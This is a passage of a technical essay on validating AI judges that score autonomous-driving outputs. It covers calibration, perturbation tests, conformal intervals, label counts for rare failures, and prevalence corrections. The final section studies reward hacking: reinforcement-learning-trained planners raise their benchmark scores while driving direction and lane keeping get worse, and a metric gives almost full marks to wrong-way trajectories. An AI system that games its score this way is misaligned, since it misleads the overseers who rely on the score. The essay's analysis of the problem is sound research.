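| Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the rate of being right | One that gives every drive the average failure rate |
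| Repeatability | Whether a second run gives the same verdict | One that repeats the same mistake |
| Response to irrelevant changes | Whether rewording the prompt changes the verdict | One that gives every drive a 3 |

Towards Data Science's *DiffuJudge-AV*, a 2026 article by a single author, applied most of these tests to the same five judges. The judges scored models' answers to questions about four-second driving videos, not driving itself. Scores ran from 1 to 5, and 2 or lower counted as a failure. One question was whether any cars were parked at the side of the road. The reference answer was that two were parked on the right. The model answered that it didn't know, and its answer had a reference score of 1.13.

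### A high correlation with few failures caught

All five judges received the question, the reference answer and a scoring guide. Three of them also received frames from the video.

| Judge | Frames | F1 on failures | Weighted kappa | Spearman | Pearson | Calibration error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0.041 | 0.057 | 0.702 | 0.753 | 0.111 | 0.85 |
| Claude | 3 | 0.612 | 0.632 | 0.703 | 0.708 | 0.252 | 1.05 |
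| Three open models combined | 0 | 0.526 | 0.701 | 0.717 | 0.803 | 0.207 | 0.92 |
| InternVL2-8B | 1 | 0.511 | 0.738 | 0.753 | 0.766 | 0.084 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1 | 0.712 | 0.837 | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0.121 | 0.57 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their order. Weighted kappa is a version of Cohen's kappa that counts each disagreement by its squared size, so confusing a 1 with a 5 costs 16 times as much as confusing a 1 with a 2. F1 combines precision and recall:

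F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose five answers deserve scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge gives them 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. The judge's scores correlate perfectly with the correct ones. But they all round to 3, so kappa on the rounded scores is 0, and the judge misses the two failures, which deserved 1 and 2.

Without frames, Claude behaved much like this judge. It gave a 3 in about 80% of its verdicts and caught only 2% of the failures. Its precision was 100%, but that may rest on one flag, since the published figures are consistent with a single correct flag among 48 failures. With three frames, Claude used the whole scale and caught 94% of failures, at 45% precision.

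The rest of the table complicates the article's explanation that this improvement came from seeing the scene. Claude's Spearman correlation was 0.702 without frames and 0.703 with them, so the frames apparently didn't help it rank the answers better. They changed how much of the scale it used. A developer who had set the failure threshold from labelled examples, perhaps at 2.8 instead of 2, might have caught many more failures without any frames. The three open models also had no frames, yet their kappa was higher than Claude's with frames.

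Claude scores better without frames than with them on Pearson correlation, average error and calibration error. A developer who used any of these measures to choose between the two versions would have picked the one that missed 98% of the failures.

The article recommends Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which did best on every measure except calibration. However, the model's published F1 of 0.712 is inconsistent with its published precision of 43% and recall of 100%, which give an F1 of 0.60. At that recall, an F1 of 0.712 would need a precision of 55%.

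Precision also depends on how common failures are. Claude with frames raised about 2.1 flags for every real failure, and 1.15 of those were false alarms. If a quarter of the test answers were failures, that means it wrongly flagged about 38% of the acceptable ones. At the same error rates, about 1 flag in 400 would be correct in a fleet where 1 clip in 1,000 is a failure.

### Calibration

A judge is well calibrated if its verdicts are right as often as its stated confidence implies. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts verdicts into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps according to group size:

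ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N is the total. Suppose a judge assigns 90% confidence to 60 verdicts, of which 48 (80%) are correct, and 60% confidence to another 40, of which 24 (60%) are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

A low overall calibration error can hide large errors in particular kinds of scene. Suppose a judge is 90% confident in every verdict, and is right on 98% of clear roads and 82% of construction zones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it is perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident about construction zones. Developers need to check calibration separately for each kind of scene they worry about, which requires labelled examples of each.

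Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor judgement. A developer can use labelled examples to learn how often the judge is right at each stated confidence, then replace the stated figure with the observed one. The usual methods don't change how the judge ranks the drives, so they can't correct a judge that ranks bad driving above good.

### Running the judge again and changing the prompt

The simplest test of stability is to ask the judge the same question repeatedly. Towards Data Science reports a test in which Qwen scored 100 answers five times at each of two temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At a temperature of 0.6, the median standard deviation of an answer's score was 0.40. If scores were normally distributed with that spread, an answer that averages 2.2 would score 2 or below, which counts as a failure, in about 31% of runs. At a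 temperature of 0, the median was 0.00, and 95% of answers had a standard deviation of 0.15 or less.

A temperature of 0 makes a verdict repeatable, but the verdict may still depend on an arbitrary choice of wording. The article therefore tests each judge with seven perturbations, which are mostly changes that shouldn't affect the score:

- swapping the order of the options
- rewording the scoring guide
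- listing the criteria in a different order
- replacing the scores 1–5 with I–V or A–E
- raising the temperature
- using different worked examples in the prompt
- shuffling the video frames

Each judge scored every answer three times under each perturbation, which gave about 22 scores per answer. This is how no more than 200 answers produced 28,400 judgements. The repeated scores provide a lot of information about stability but don't add any new driving scenes.

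For Claude without frames, four of the changes (wording, criteria order, score labels and temperature) each moved the average score by about 0.4. That is nearly a fifth of the range Claude used, which was only 1.3 to 3.5. The average score from the combined open models never moved by more than 0.15, perhaps partly because averaging several models cancels out some of their shifts. The average score from Qwen, the most accurate judge, moved by 0.44 when the score labels changed. The article recommends always using the same labels with Qwen. This would make its scores consistent, but a developer would still need human verdicts to know which labels give the right scores.

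Shuffling frames doesn't belong with the other changes, because a good judge of driving should sometimes change its verdict when the order changes. The order shows whether the gap to the car ahead is closing. Shuffling also couldn't affect Qwen or InternVL2, which received only one frame.

For a judge like DriveJudge, irrelevant changes would include listing the seven rules in a different order or drawing the trajectory in another colour. Testing several changes at once makes it harder to tell which one changed the score. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a regression method that estimates such effects together, including the effect of using a model instead of a human grader. The method's Bayesian version gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which is useful when the sample is small.

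### Conformal intervals

*DiffuJudge-AV* also uses the repeated scores to estimate a corrected score and its uncertainty. The correction, known as Tweedie's formula, treats a score as a noisy measurement:

corrected score = observed score + σ² × slope of log p at the observed score

σ² is the variance of the noise, and p describes how often the judge gives each score to that answer. The formula moves an unusual score towards the scores the judge gives most often. It assumes that the noisy scores are centred on the true score. If an answer deserves a 1 but the judge gives it about 3 under every perturbation, the corrected score will also be about 3, with little apparent uncertainty.

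The spread of scores was a weak guide to errors. Among the judges with frames, Qwen showed the clearest relation between an answer's spread and the size of its error, but the correlation was only 0.26, so spread accounts for about 7% of the variation in error. Sending the answers with the widest spread to human reviewers would catch some mistakes but miss many others whose scores vary as little as those of correct answers.

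The article then turns the uncertainty into a conformal interval, a range designed to contain the reference score a chosen share of the time, in this case 90%. The method needs a set of answers with known reference scores. For each one, it divides the judge's error by the estimated uncertainty, then finds the value q that 90% of these ratios stay below. The interval for a new answer is:

corrected score ± q × uncertainty

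If q is 3, an answer with a score of 2.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2 gets an interval from 1.4 to 2.6. With an uncertainty of 0.8, the interval goes from -0.4, which is below the bottom of the scale, to 4.4. A final step adjusts the endpoints to valid scores.

The method works even if the judge is inaccurate, because large errors simply make q larger. The price is wide intervals.

| Judge | Test answers | Share containing the reference score | Average width |
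|---|---|---|---|
| Claude without frames | 80 | 95% | 4.51 |
| Three open models combined | 80 | 100% | 4.50 |
| Claude with frames | 20 | 100% | 3.50 |

All three met the 90% target, but so would a judge that always answered "between 1 and 5". The scale spans only 4 points, so a width of 4.5 presumably counts the scores in the interval. The intervals without frames would then usually contain both a failing 2 and a passing 4. Under the article's proposal, answers with narrow intervals would be released or escalated automatically, and a person would review the rest. With intervals this wide, a person would have to review nearly everything. The conformal results also leave out Qwen, the judge the article recommends.

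The 90% guarantee is an average, so it could hold overall while most failures fell outside their intervals. To address this, the article reports coverage separately for failing, middling and passing answers, and it was above 92% in each group. The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the ones used to calculate q. They may not in driving, where each software update can produce new kinds of mistakes.

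### The model behind the reference scores

The reference scores in *DiffuJudge-AV* came from Lingo-Judge, not from people. Lingo-Judge is a text classifier that Marcu, Chen and colleagues developed at the driving company Wayve and described in *LingoQA* (2023). It takes a question, a human's answer and a model's answer, and gives the probability that the model's answer is correct. Each question has two human answers, and the higher of the two probabilities counts.

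Marcu and colleagues trained Lingo-Judge on answers that people had marked as right or wrong, and it agreed with people on 95% of a held-out set. GPT-4 reached about 91% on the same measure. They also had people score the answers of 15 models and two groups of humans, and compared the 17 average scores with Lingo-Judge's. The Pearson correlation was 0.993 and the Spearman correlation 0.950.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because errors on single answers can cancel out in an average. CIDEr, an older measure that counts matching word sequences, had a Pearson correlation of 0.878 on the same 17 averages, yet it gave a high score to an answer that said green traffic lights were red. Including human answers also makes a high correlation easier to reach, because people scored 93.3% with the full video and no model in the published comparison reached 58%.

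Lingo-Judge was much less accurate on answers written in an unfamiliar style. The model FUYU gave long and mostly incorrect answers, which people scored at 17.7% on average and Lingo-Judge at 45.4%. Lingo-Judge's verdicts matched people's on only 64.9% of these answers. If these figures describe the same set of right-or-wrong verdicts, Lingo-Judge marked about 38% of FUYU's wrong answers as correct.

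This affects the results in *DiffuJudge-AV*. If Lingo-Judge accepted a wrong answer, a judge that caught the mistake was counted as raising a false alarm, so the true precision of Claude with frames may be higher than 45%. Lingo-Judge also doesn't receive the video, so the comparison between judges with and without frames measures how well each agrees with a model that had no frames. A judge that used the frames to spot an error in the reference answer would score lower for it.

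The five-point reference scores are also questionable, because Lingo-Judge was trained only to separate right answers from wrong ones. A middling score may mean that Lingo-Judge was unsure rather than that the answer was half right. The article uses only scores in which Lingo-Judge was highly confident, which should reduce this problem but probably also makes the test easier. It lists the lack of human scores as a limitation and describes a plan to have experts score 50 of the hardest answers. The runs with frames also covered only 100 answers, while those without covered 200, so part of any difference may come from the choice of answers.

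### Judges with and without images

An earlier experiment seems to contradict *DiffuJudge-AV*. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced CODA-LM, a benchmark of images with unusual objects on the road, where models describe the scene, explain a marked object or suggest how to drive. They had people and model judges rank pairs of answers, and found that a judge without images agreed with people more often than one with images.

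The sample had 50 cases per task, but the published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 49. The table shows the number of pairs on which each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | What it received | Scene description | Marked object | Driving suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reference answer | 41 | 42 | 44 |
| GPT-4V | Image | 34 | 37 | 34 |
| GPT-4V | Image and reference answer | 39 | 39 | 43 |

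GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, did much worse than the text-only judge when it had only the image. When it also had the reference answer, it was behind by only two, three and one pairs. Most of the original gap therefore came from the missing reference answer, and the remaining difference is too small to show that images did any harm.

In *DiffuJudge-AV*, every judge had the reference answer, so the fair comparison is with the first and last rows of the CODA-LM table. On that comparison, the two experiments largely agree that adding images made little difference to how well the judges ordered the answers. Claude's Spearman correlation was about 0.70 with or without images, and GPT-4V had slightly fewer matching pairs with them. Claude's large gain came from using more of the scale, which CODA-LM couldn't detect because it tested only rankings. A judge that scored one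 answer 3.1 and the other 3.0 would have got full credit for the pair.

A judge that reviews a fleet's drives won't have reference answers, because nobody has written down the right response to each of millions of drives. The closest CODA-LM result is therefore for GPT-4V with only an image, which agreed with people on 69–76% of pairs. Current models are much stronger, but developers should still test them without reference answers.

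Reference answers can also be incomplete. The CODA-LM instructions penalise a model for mentioning objects that the reference doesn't include, so a model could lose points for mentioning a real cyclist that the annotators missed. Text-only judging is still used despite this weakness. *Drive by Hindsight and Foresight* (2026) uses the DriveLMM-o1 benchmark's official judge, GPT-4o mini without images. This judge even scores how well a response follows traffic law, using only the question, the human-written reasoning and answer, and the response.

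A judge that is given an image may still fail to use it. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) altered images so that they conflicted with the text in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. Existing judges often followed the answer's text over their own reading of the image, and tended to reward plausible answers over visually correct ones. DriveCritic could have the same weakness, since it receives lane-keeping and progress scores as text alongside its images.

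The experiment suggests supplementing the seven perturbations with changes that *should* affect the verdict. For example, a tester could remove the parked lorry that justified leaving the lane but keep the trajectory and the text the same. A judge that still excuses the manoeuvre probably didn't base its verdict on the lorry. This test would also expose a judge that passes every stability test by giving every drive a 3.

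### A Turing test for an evaluator

In *Toward the intelligence evaluation of high-level autonomous vehicles*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University in Shanghai checked their evaluator in two other ways. To build it, they had a large language model evaluate recordings of real driving. They then trained a neural network, the final evaluator, to predict the language model's evaluations from measured quantities.

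The language model's evaluations had a pass rate of 86.75% in what the researchers call a Turing test. A standard Turing test checks whether people can tell a machine's work from a human's. If people had to pick the machine's evaluation from a pair and couldn't tell the difference, they would be wrong about half the time. The higher rate therefore probably means that people accepted most of the evaluations as something a human might have written. Interpreting it requires knowing how often people accept evaluations that experts wrote.

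Even a perfect pass rate would show only that the evaluations were believable. An evaluator that called every drive "cautious, with slight hesitation at the junction" might pass easily and still miss a dangerous merge. The test also covered only the language model's evaluations, so it would miss any errors the network added when it learned to imitate them.

The second check is more relevant because it tested the network itself. Zhang and colleagues applied the network to results from the OnSite Autonomous Driving Challenge, a competition for driving systems, and report that its judgments agreed closely with those of human experts and were better than those of traditional methods. This is good evidence that the network can judge driving systems in scenario tests roughly as experts do, but weaker evidence that it can judge single manoeuvres. Competition entries can differ widely in quality,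 and as with Lingo-Judge's 17 averages, an evaluator can rank whole systems correctly while making many mistakes on individual drives.

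## How many labelled failures a validation needs

A judge's miss rate is the share of bad drives that it accepts, so only the failures in a test set provide evidence about it, even if the set also contains thousands of acceptable clips. If the set has only 20 failures, a judge that misses 10% of bad drives has a 12% chance of catching them all and showing a measured miss rate of zero.

Suppose a judge's true miss rate is 1%. Its chance of catching n independent failures in a row is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So if a judge catches all 299 failures in a test, its developers can claim with 95% confidence that its miss rate is below 1%. After n failures with no misses, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is approximately 3/n. DriveJudge's test set has about 250 failures, so even a perfect result would show only that the miss rate was below about 1.2%.

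Every miss makes the same claim more expensive:

| Misses in the test | Labelled failures needed to claim a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |

Developers have to choose the size of the test before they see the results. If they start with 299 failures and add more whenever the judge misses one, they give a bad judge extra chances to pass. To be likely to pass, a judge also needs a true miss rate well below the claimed limit. A judge with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of catching all 299.

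In ordinary driving, most of the work goes into finding the failures. If 1 clip in 1,000 is bad, people have to label about 300,000 random clips to find 300 failures. At 20 seconds per clip, a single rater would have to watch nearly 1,700 hours of video. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) describes the same problem for models that write code. The number of labelled outputs needed for a given relative precision is inversely proportional to the failure rate, and measuring rare security failures in two versions of a model would have taken a few hundred thousand outputs.

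### A million clips

Suppose 0.1% of a million clips are failures, and a judge catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable clips.

| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad clips | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Acceptable clips | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of all clips, and about 8% of its flags are real failures. Medical tests for rare diseases have the same problem, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula. If r is the failure rate, c the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable clips that it flags:

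share of flags that are real = c·r / (c·r + f·(1 − r))

Such a judge would still be useful for finding problems, since people could find 900 failures by reviewing 10,890 clips. They would miss the other 100 unless they also audited the clips the judge passed.

About one passed clip in 9,900 is a missed failure, so a random audit of 10,000 passed clips finds about one, and 36% of such audits find none. Finding none is weak evidence because, by the 3/n approximation, up to 3 in 10,000 passed clips could still be failures, or about 297 in the whole million. Since the judge caught 900, it could be missing a quarter of all failures. To show a miss rate below 1% this way, people would have to check about 300,000 passed clips without finding a failure, which would take as many labels as random labelling.

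### Correcting a failure rate for the judge's mistakes

A developer may also want to use the judge to measure how often the car drives badly. The judge's flag rate of 1.09% is almost 11 times the true failure rate, because most of the flags are false alarms. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives the standard correction. Flags come from caught failures and false alarms, so the flag rate equals c·r + f·(1 − r). Solving for the failure rate gives:

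r = (flag rate − f) / (c − f)

In the example, this is (1.089% − 1%) / (90% − 1%), which gives the correct 0.1%. But the developer has to estimate f from labelled clips, and a small error in it has a large effect:

| False-alarm rate used in the correction | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0.21% |
| 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1.1% | −0.01% |

*Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero. Here, that would mean reporting no failures in a fleet that has 1,000 per million clips. Estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 labelled acceptable clips, and even then the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to twice the true value. The catch rate matters much less, since using 80% instead of 90% would change the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

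Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for model judges, with a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates. They also show when the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that classifies 99% of good cases and 99% of bad ones correctly improves precision only if the failure rate is above about 1%, even with unlimited verdicts. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a judge would have to classify 99.9% of each correctly. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons of chatbot answers was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

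A safety review may only need to know whether the failure rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that limits the risk of approving an unsafe system. The test converts the limit into a flag rate, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty about the judge's errors. The system passes only if its actual flag rate is below the lowered one. Suppose the limit in the example is 0.2% and people have labelled 10,000 random clips. The limit corresponds to a flag rate of 1.18%, which the test lowers to about 1.01%. The actual flag rate is 1.09%, so the system doesn't pass, even though its true failure rate is 0.1%, half the limit.

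The same 10,000 labels would probably have been enough without the judge. They would contain about 10 failures. A system at the limit would have about 20, and would have 10 or fewer only 1% of the time. Feng and colleagues' main example uses a limit of 25%, where a judge can help much more.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces the instability by keeping the estimated error rates within a plausible range. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or 30% with cases also grouped by the judge's confidence. If the range is wrong, the method introduces some bias, which is harder to accept in a safety claim than in a comparison of chatbots.

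### Combining many verdicts with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's average directly, without estimating c and f:

estimate = judge's flag rate on all clips + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labelled clips

A verdict is 1 for a failure and 0 for an acceptable drive. If people label 10,000 random clips from the example, they should find about 10 failures, while the judge flags about 109. The human verdicts are therefore 0.99 percentage points lower on average, and subtracting this from the judge's flag rate of 1.09% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.1%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that such estimates are right on average even if the judge is biased.

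A single estimate can still be far off. If the labelled clips include 110 false alarms instead of 100, as can easily happen by chance, the estimate drops to about zero. Counting the 10 human-labelled failures and ignoring the judge would have given the right answer. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of each method. In this example, plain PPI has 10 times the variance of an estimate based on the human labels alone.

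A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the judge's verdicts by a weight chosen to minimise the variance. The best weight here is only about 0.08, so the method mostly ignores the judge. With unlimited verdicts, the share of human labels it saves is the square of the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. The same judge can therefore save most of the labels on a test set full of failures and almost none in a fleet:

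| Failure rate | Correlation with human verdicts | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23.3%, as in DriveJudge's test set | 0.91 | 83% |
| 1% | 0.65 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 0.27 | 7% |

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a related limit: if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of removing its bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. The paper is about language models judging newer, better ones, but the judge of a good driving system is in a similar position, because in the example the car drives badly in 0.1% of clips and the judge is wrong about 1% of them. The paper also warns against relying on agreement rates, and the judge in the example overstates the failure rate elevenfold even though it agrees with people on 99% of clips.

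PPI works much better for everyday averages. In Nvidia's *Sim2Val* project, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same idea to combine real drives with simulated versions of them. They estimated the average closest distance to another vehicle at intersections from 138 real drives with matching simulations and 781 further simulations. The estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives, because the simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995. They caution that their method estimates averages and may not capture rare, dangerous cases.

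All of this assumes that the labelled clips are a random sample of the driving in question. Labels from a company's incident reports would show only how the judge does on incidents. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work that applies PPI to AI evaluation also assumes that earlier results don't influence which cases people label next. A team that labels more cyclist clips after finding a bad one breaks this assumption and needs one of the newer methods that don't require it.

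### Cheaper ways to find failures

Labelling clips that the judge has flagged finds failures much faster than labelling random ones. In the example, 1,000 random clips contain about one failure, while 1,000 flagged clips contain about 83. But the judge has caught all 83, so developers can't use them to measure what it misses. They need to find failures without relying on the judge, for example by looking for hard braking, complaints from other road users, or clips flagged by a second evaluator that works differently. Failures found this way may still be easier for the judge to catch than those that produce none of these signals.

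If every clip has a known chance of selection, weighting can remove the bias. A clip from a group sampled at 1 in 1,000 counts as 1,000 clips. The estimate is right on average but can vary widely between samples. If people label every clip the judge flags and 1 in 1,000 of those it passes, they label about 11,900 clips in total. About 90% of the time, they find no missed failures, and the judge appears to catch every failure. If they find one, it counts as 1,000, and the judge appears to catch only 47% of failures.

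*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) collects more human labels for the cases where a model's predictions are most uncertain, and weights the results to compensate. This depends on the model being uncertain where it is wrong. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of using judges' scores to choose which text outputs people should label. One simple method was hard to beat. It sorts the outputs into ten groups by score, has people label a random sample from each group in proportion to its size, and averages their verdicts. Using the scores to correct this estimate further reduced the squared error by only 1.00–5.27%.

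Labelling some groups more heavily sometimes helped more than proportional sampling, but it could also make the estimate worse when a judge was confident about outputs on which human verdicts varied. Bad drives that a judge confidently passes would cause the same problem. Proportional sampling avoids this problem, but still finds only about one failure per 1,000 clips.

Developers can also plant failures by mixing known bad clips into the ones the judge receives. They could plant 300 in a day and use the same clips to check whether human reviewers are paying attention. However, the result applies only to the kinds of failure the developers thought of. Suppose the planted clips represent 80% of real failures, and the judge misses 1% of those but half of the rest. Its true miss rate is then 10.8%, although the measured rate is 1%. Edited clips may also contain visual flaws that make them easier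 to detect.

Simulation can produce many crashes and label them automatically. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) steered simulated highway traffic towards behaviour likely to cause an accident, then weighted each result by how likely that behaviour was in normal traffic. This was 2 to 20 times as fast as simulating ordinary traffic and waiting for accidents.

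The search can miss whole categories of crash. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) warns that some methods of this kind can dangerously underestimate the probability of failure without any warning sign. If a search finds many rear-end collisions but no collisions with turning lorries, the estimate can look precise because all the results agree. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore proposes checking how many simulated failures there are, whether they match the common real ones, and whether they cover the full variety of real failures. Even a perfect set of crashes would leave out unreasonable driving that ends without a collision, which people would still have to label.

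### Clips from the same drive

The figure of 299 assumes that the failures are independent. Ten clips of a car creeping through the same construction zone have the same cones, light and traffic, so a judge that misses one will probably miss others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes this point about exam-style tests in which several questions are about the same passage. If the results within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation, and treating its members as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow.

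Between the two extremes, a common approximation for n clips in groups of k, with a correlation of ρ within each group, is:

effective number of clips = n / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

If 300 failures come from 30 drives, with 10 per drive and a correlation of 0.5 within each drive, they provide about as much information as 55 independent failures. Catching all of them would show that the judge's miss rate is below 5.3%, whereas catching 300 independent failures would show that it is below 1%. DriveJudge's data is partly grouped in this way, with about three labelled windows per segment of driving. Developers should also keep all the clips from one drive on the same side of the split between training and test data. Otherwise the judge may be tested on scenes it saw in training, and the test will overstate how well it does on new ones.

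### When old figures stop applying

A new judge is the easiest change to deal with. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that developers can run it on the existing labelled examples without collecting new human labels. But they need fresh failures if they used the old ones to choose between many candidate judges, because the best scorer may have done well on that set by chance.

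Validating the judge for a new driving model is harder, because the old clips show the old model's driving. Suppose the new model fails just as often but in less familiar ways, so that the judge catches 45% of its failures instead of 90%. The flag rate falls from 1.09% to 1.04%. If the Rogan–Gladen correction still uses the judge's old error rates, it gives a failure rate of 0.05%, and the new model appears to be twice as safe as the old one.

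Fiedler found a real case of this kind in biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at marking answers from Qwen 2.5 than from Gemma 3. Youden's J, which is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma. J is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, though it exaggerated the lead.

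Fiedler recommends publishing J and both error rates with confidence intervals, stating whether the labels came from the model now under test, and making a weaker claim if J is low or differs between models. When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate can be unstable even with a high J. This happens with the judge in the running example, whose J of 0.89 is higher than any in Fiedler's main case study.

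A new city can change the failure rate, the judge's error rates, or both. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if only the failure rate changes, whereas PPI needs new labels. But *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* stresses that the correction needs accuracy figures that are unbiased for the specific application. If tram tracks raise the judge's false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.2%, a correction using the old error rates would give a failure rate of 0.32%, more than three times the true figure.

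A company that updates its driving software every month is unlikely to collect 300 fresh failures each time. It could settle for showing that the judge's miss rate is below 10%, which takes 29 independent failures if the judge catches them all. Finding 29 failures takes about 29,000 random clips if 1 in 1,000 shows a failure, and about 58,000 if the new software fails half as often.

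## What happens when a system is trained against its score

A company with a good judge of driving will want to train its planner to earn higher scores from that judge. That training can make the judge less reliable, even if the judge itself doesn't change. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) states as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

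Any score is the true quality of the driving plus an error. A planner that selects for high scores will therefore find trajectories the judge overrates as well as good ones. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a planner's candidate trajectories is dangerous but gets the judge's top score, and the judge is right about the rest. A test on random candidates would show 99.9% accuracy. If the planner generates 64 candidates and follows the one with the highest score, there is a 6% chance that at least one of them is dangerous and gets the top score. With 640 candidates, the chance is 47%.

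Reinforcement learning has a similar effect over many training steps, because it makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore argues that a reward model, a learned judge that supplies the training signal, must be reliable on the outputs that training will favour, as well as on existing labels. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising language-model outputs against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a stronger one, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This happened both with reinforcement learning and when they picked the best of several outputs.

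### Four steps from a plan to a score

The most detailed evidence from driving concerns hand-written rules. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, compared published planners before and after optimisation. Most of the planners had been optimised for PDMS, the predecessor of EPDMS, or for a variant of it:

PDMS = (NC · DAC) × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C) / 12

The abbreviations are the same as in EPDMS, except that C is a single comfort check. Zhu and colleagues split the scoring into four steps:

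- execution, where a simulated controller and vehicle try to follow the planned trajectory
- measurement, where code measures the resulting motion, such as its peak acceleration
- subscore, where a rule turns each measurement into a value from 0 to 1
- aggregation, where a formula combines the subscores

If D is a measured behaviour, c = h(D) is its subscore and G is the aggregation formula, the effect of a small change in D on the total score S is:

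∂S/∂D = ∂G/∂c · h′(D)

The first factor is zero if the formula leaves the subscore out, and the second is zero if the behaviour stays on the same side of a threshold. In either case, the planner can drive worse without losing points. The controller can also smooth away a change before anything is measured.

NAVSIM calculates driving direction but gives it a weight of zero in PDMS. To test the effect of this, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of trajectories in 37 scenes. One trajectory in each pair followed the centre of the route, and the other had the same speeds but ran 1.75 or 3.5 m to one side, against the direction of traffic. Both passed the collision and drivable-area checks, made almost equal progress, and had identical scores for time to collision and comfort. The wrong-way trajectories travelled an average of 8.8 m against the traffic, but their average PDMS differed from that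 of the centred trajectories by only 0.000019.

If the direction check had multiplied the score, as it does in EPDMS, the wrong-way trajectories would have scored 0.797 lower. But even this check gives full marks to a car that travels less than 2 m the wrong way in any one second, so a car could keep driving on the wrong side of the road at 1.9 m/s without a penalty.

### Higher scores with worse direction and lane keeping

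The gap also appeared in real planners. The table shows results before and after reinforcement learning. For DiffusionDrive, it instead compares version 1, which was trained by imitating human drives, with version 2, which added reinforcement learning.

| Planner | PDMS | Driving direction | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 |
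| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 |

Four of the five planners got worse at lane keeping, which PDMS doesn't include. Some of that decline may be harmless, since the lane-keeping rule also penalises a car for going round a stopped vehicle. The decline in driving-direction scores is harder to justify, although for Qwen-Drive it was too small to distinguish from chance.

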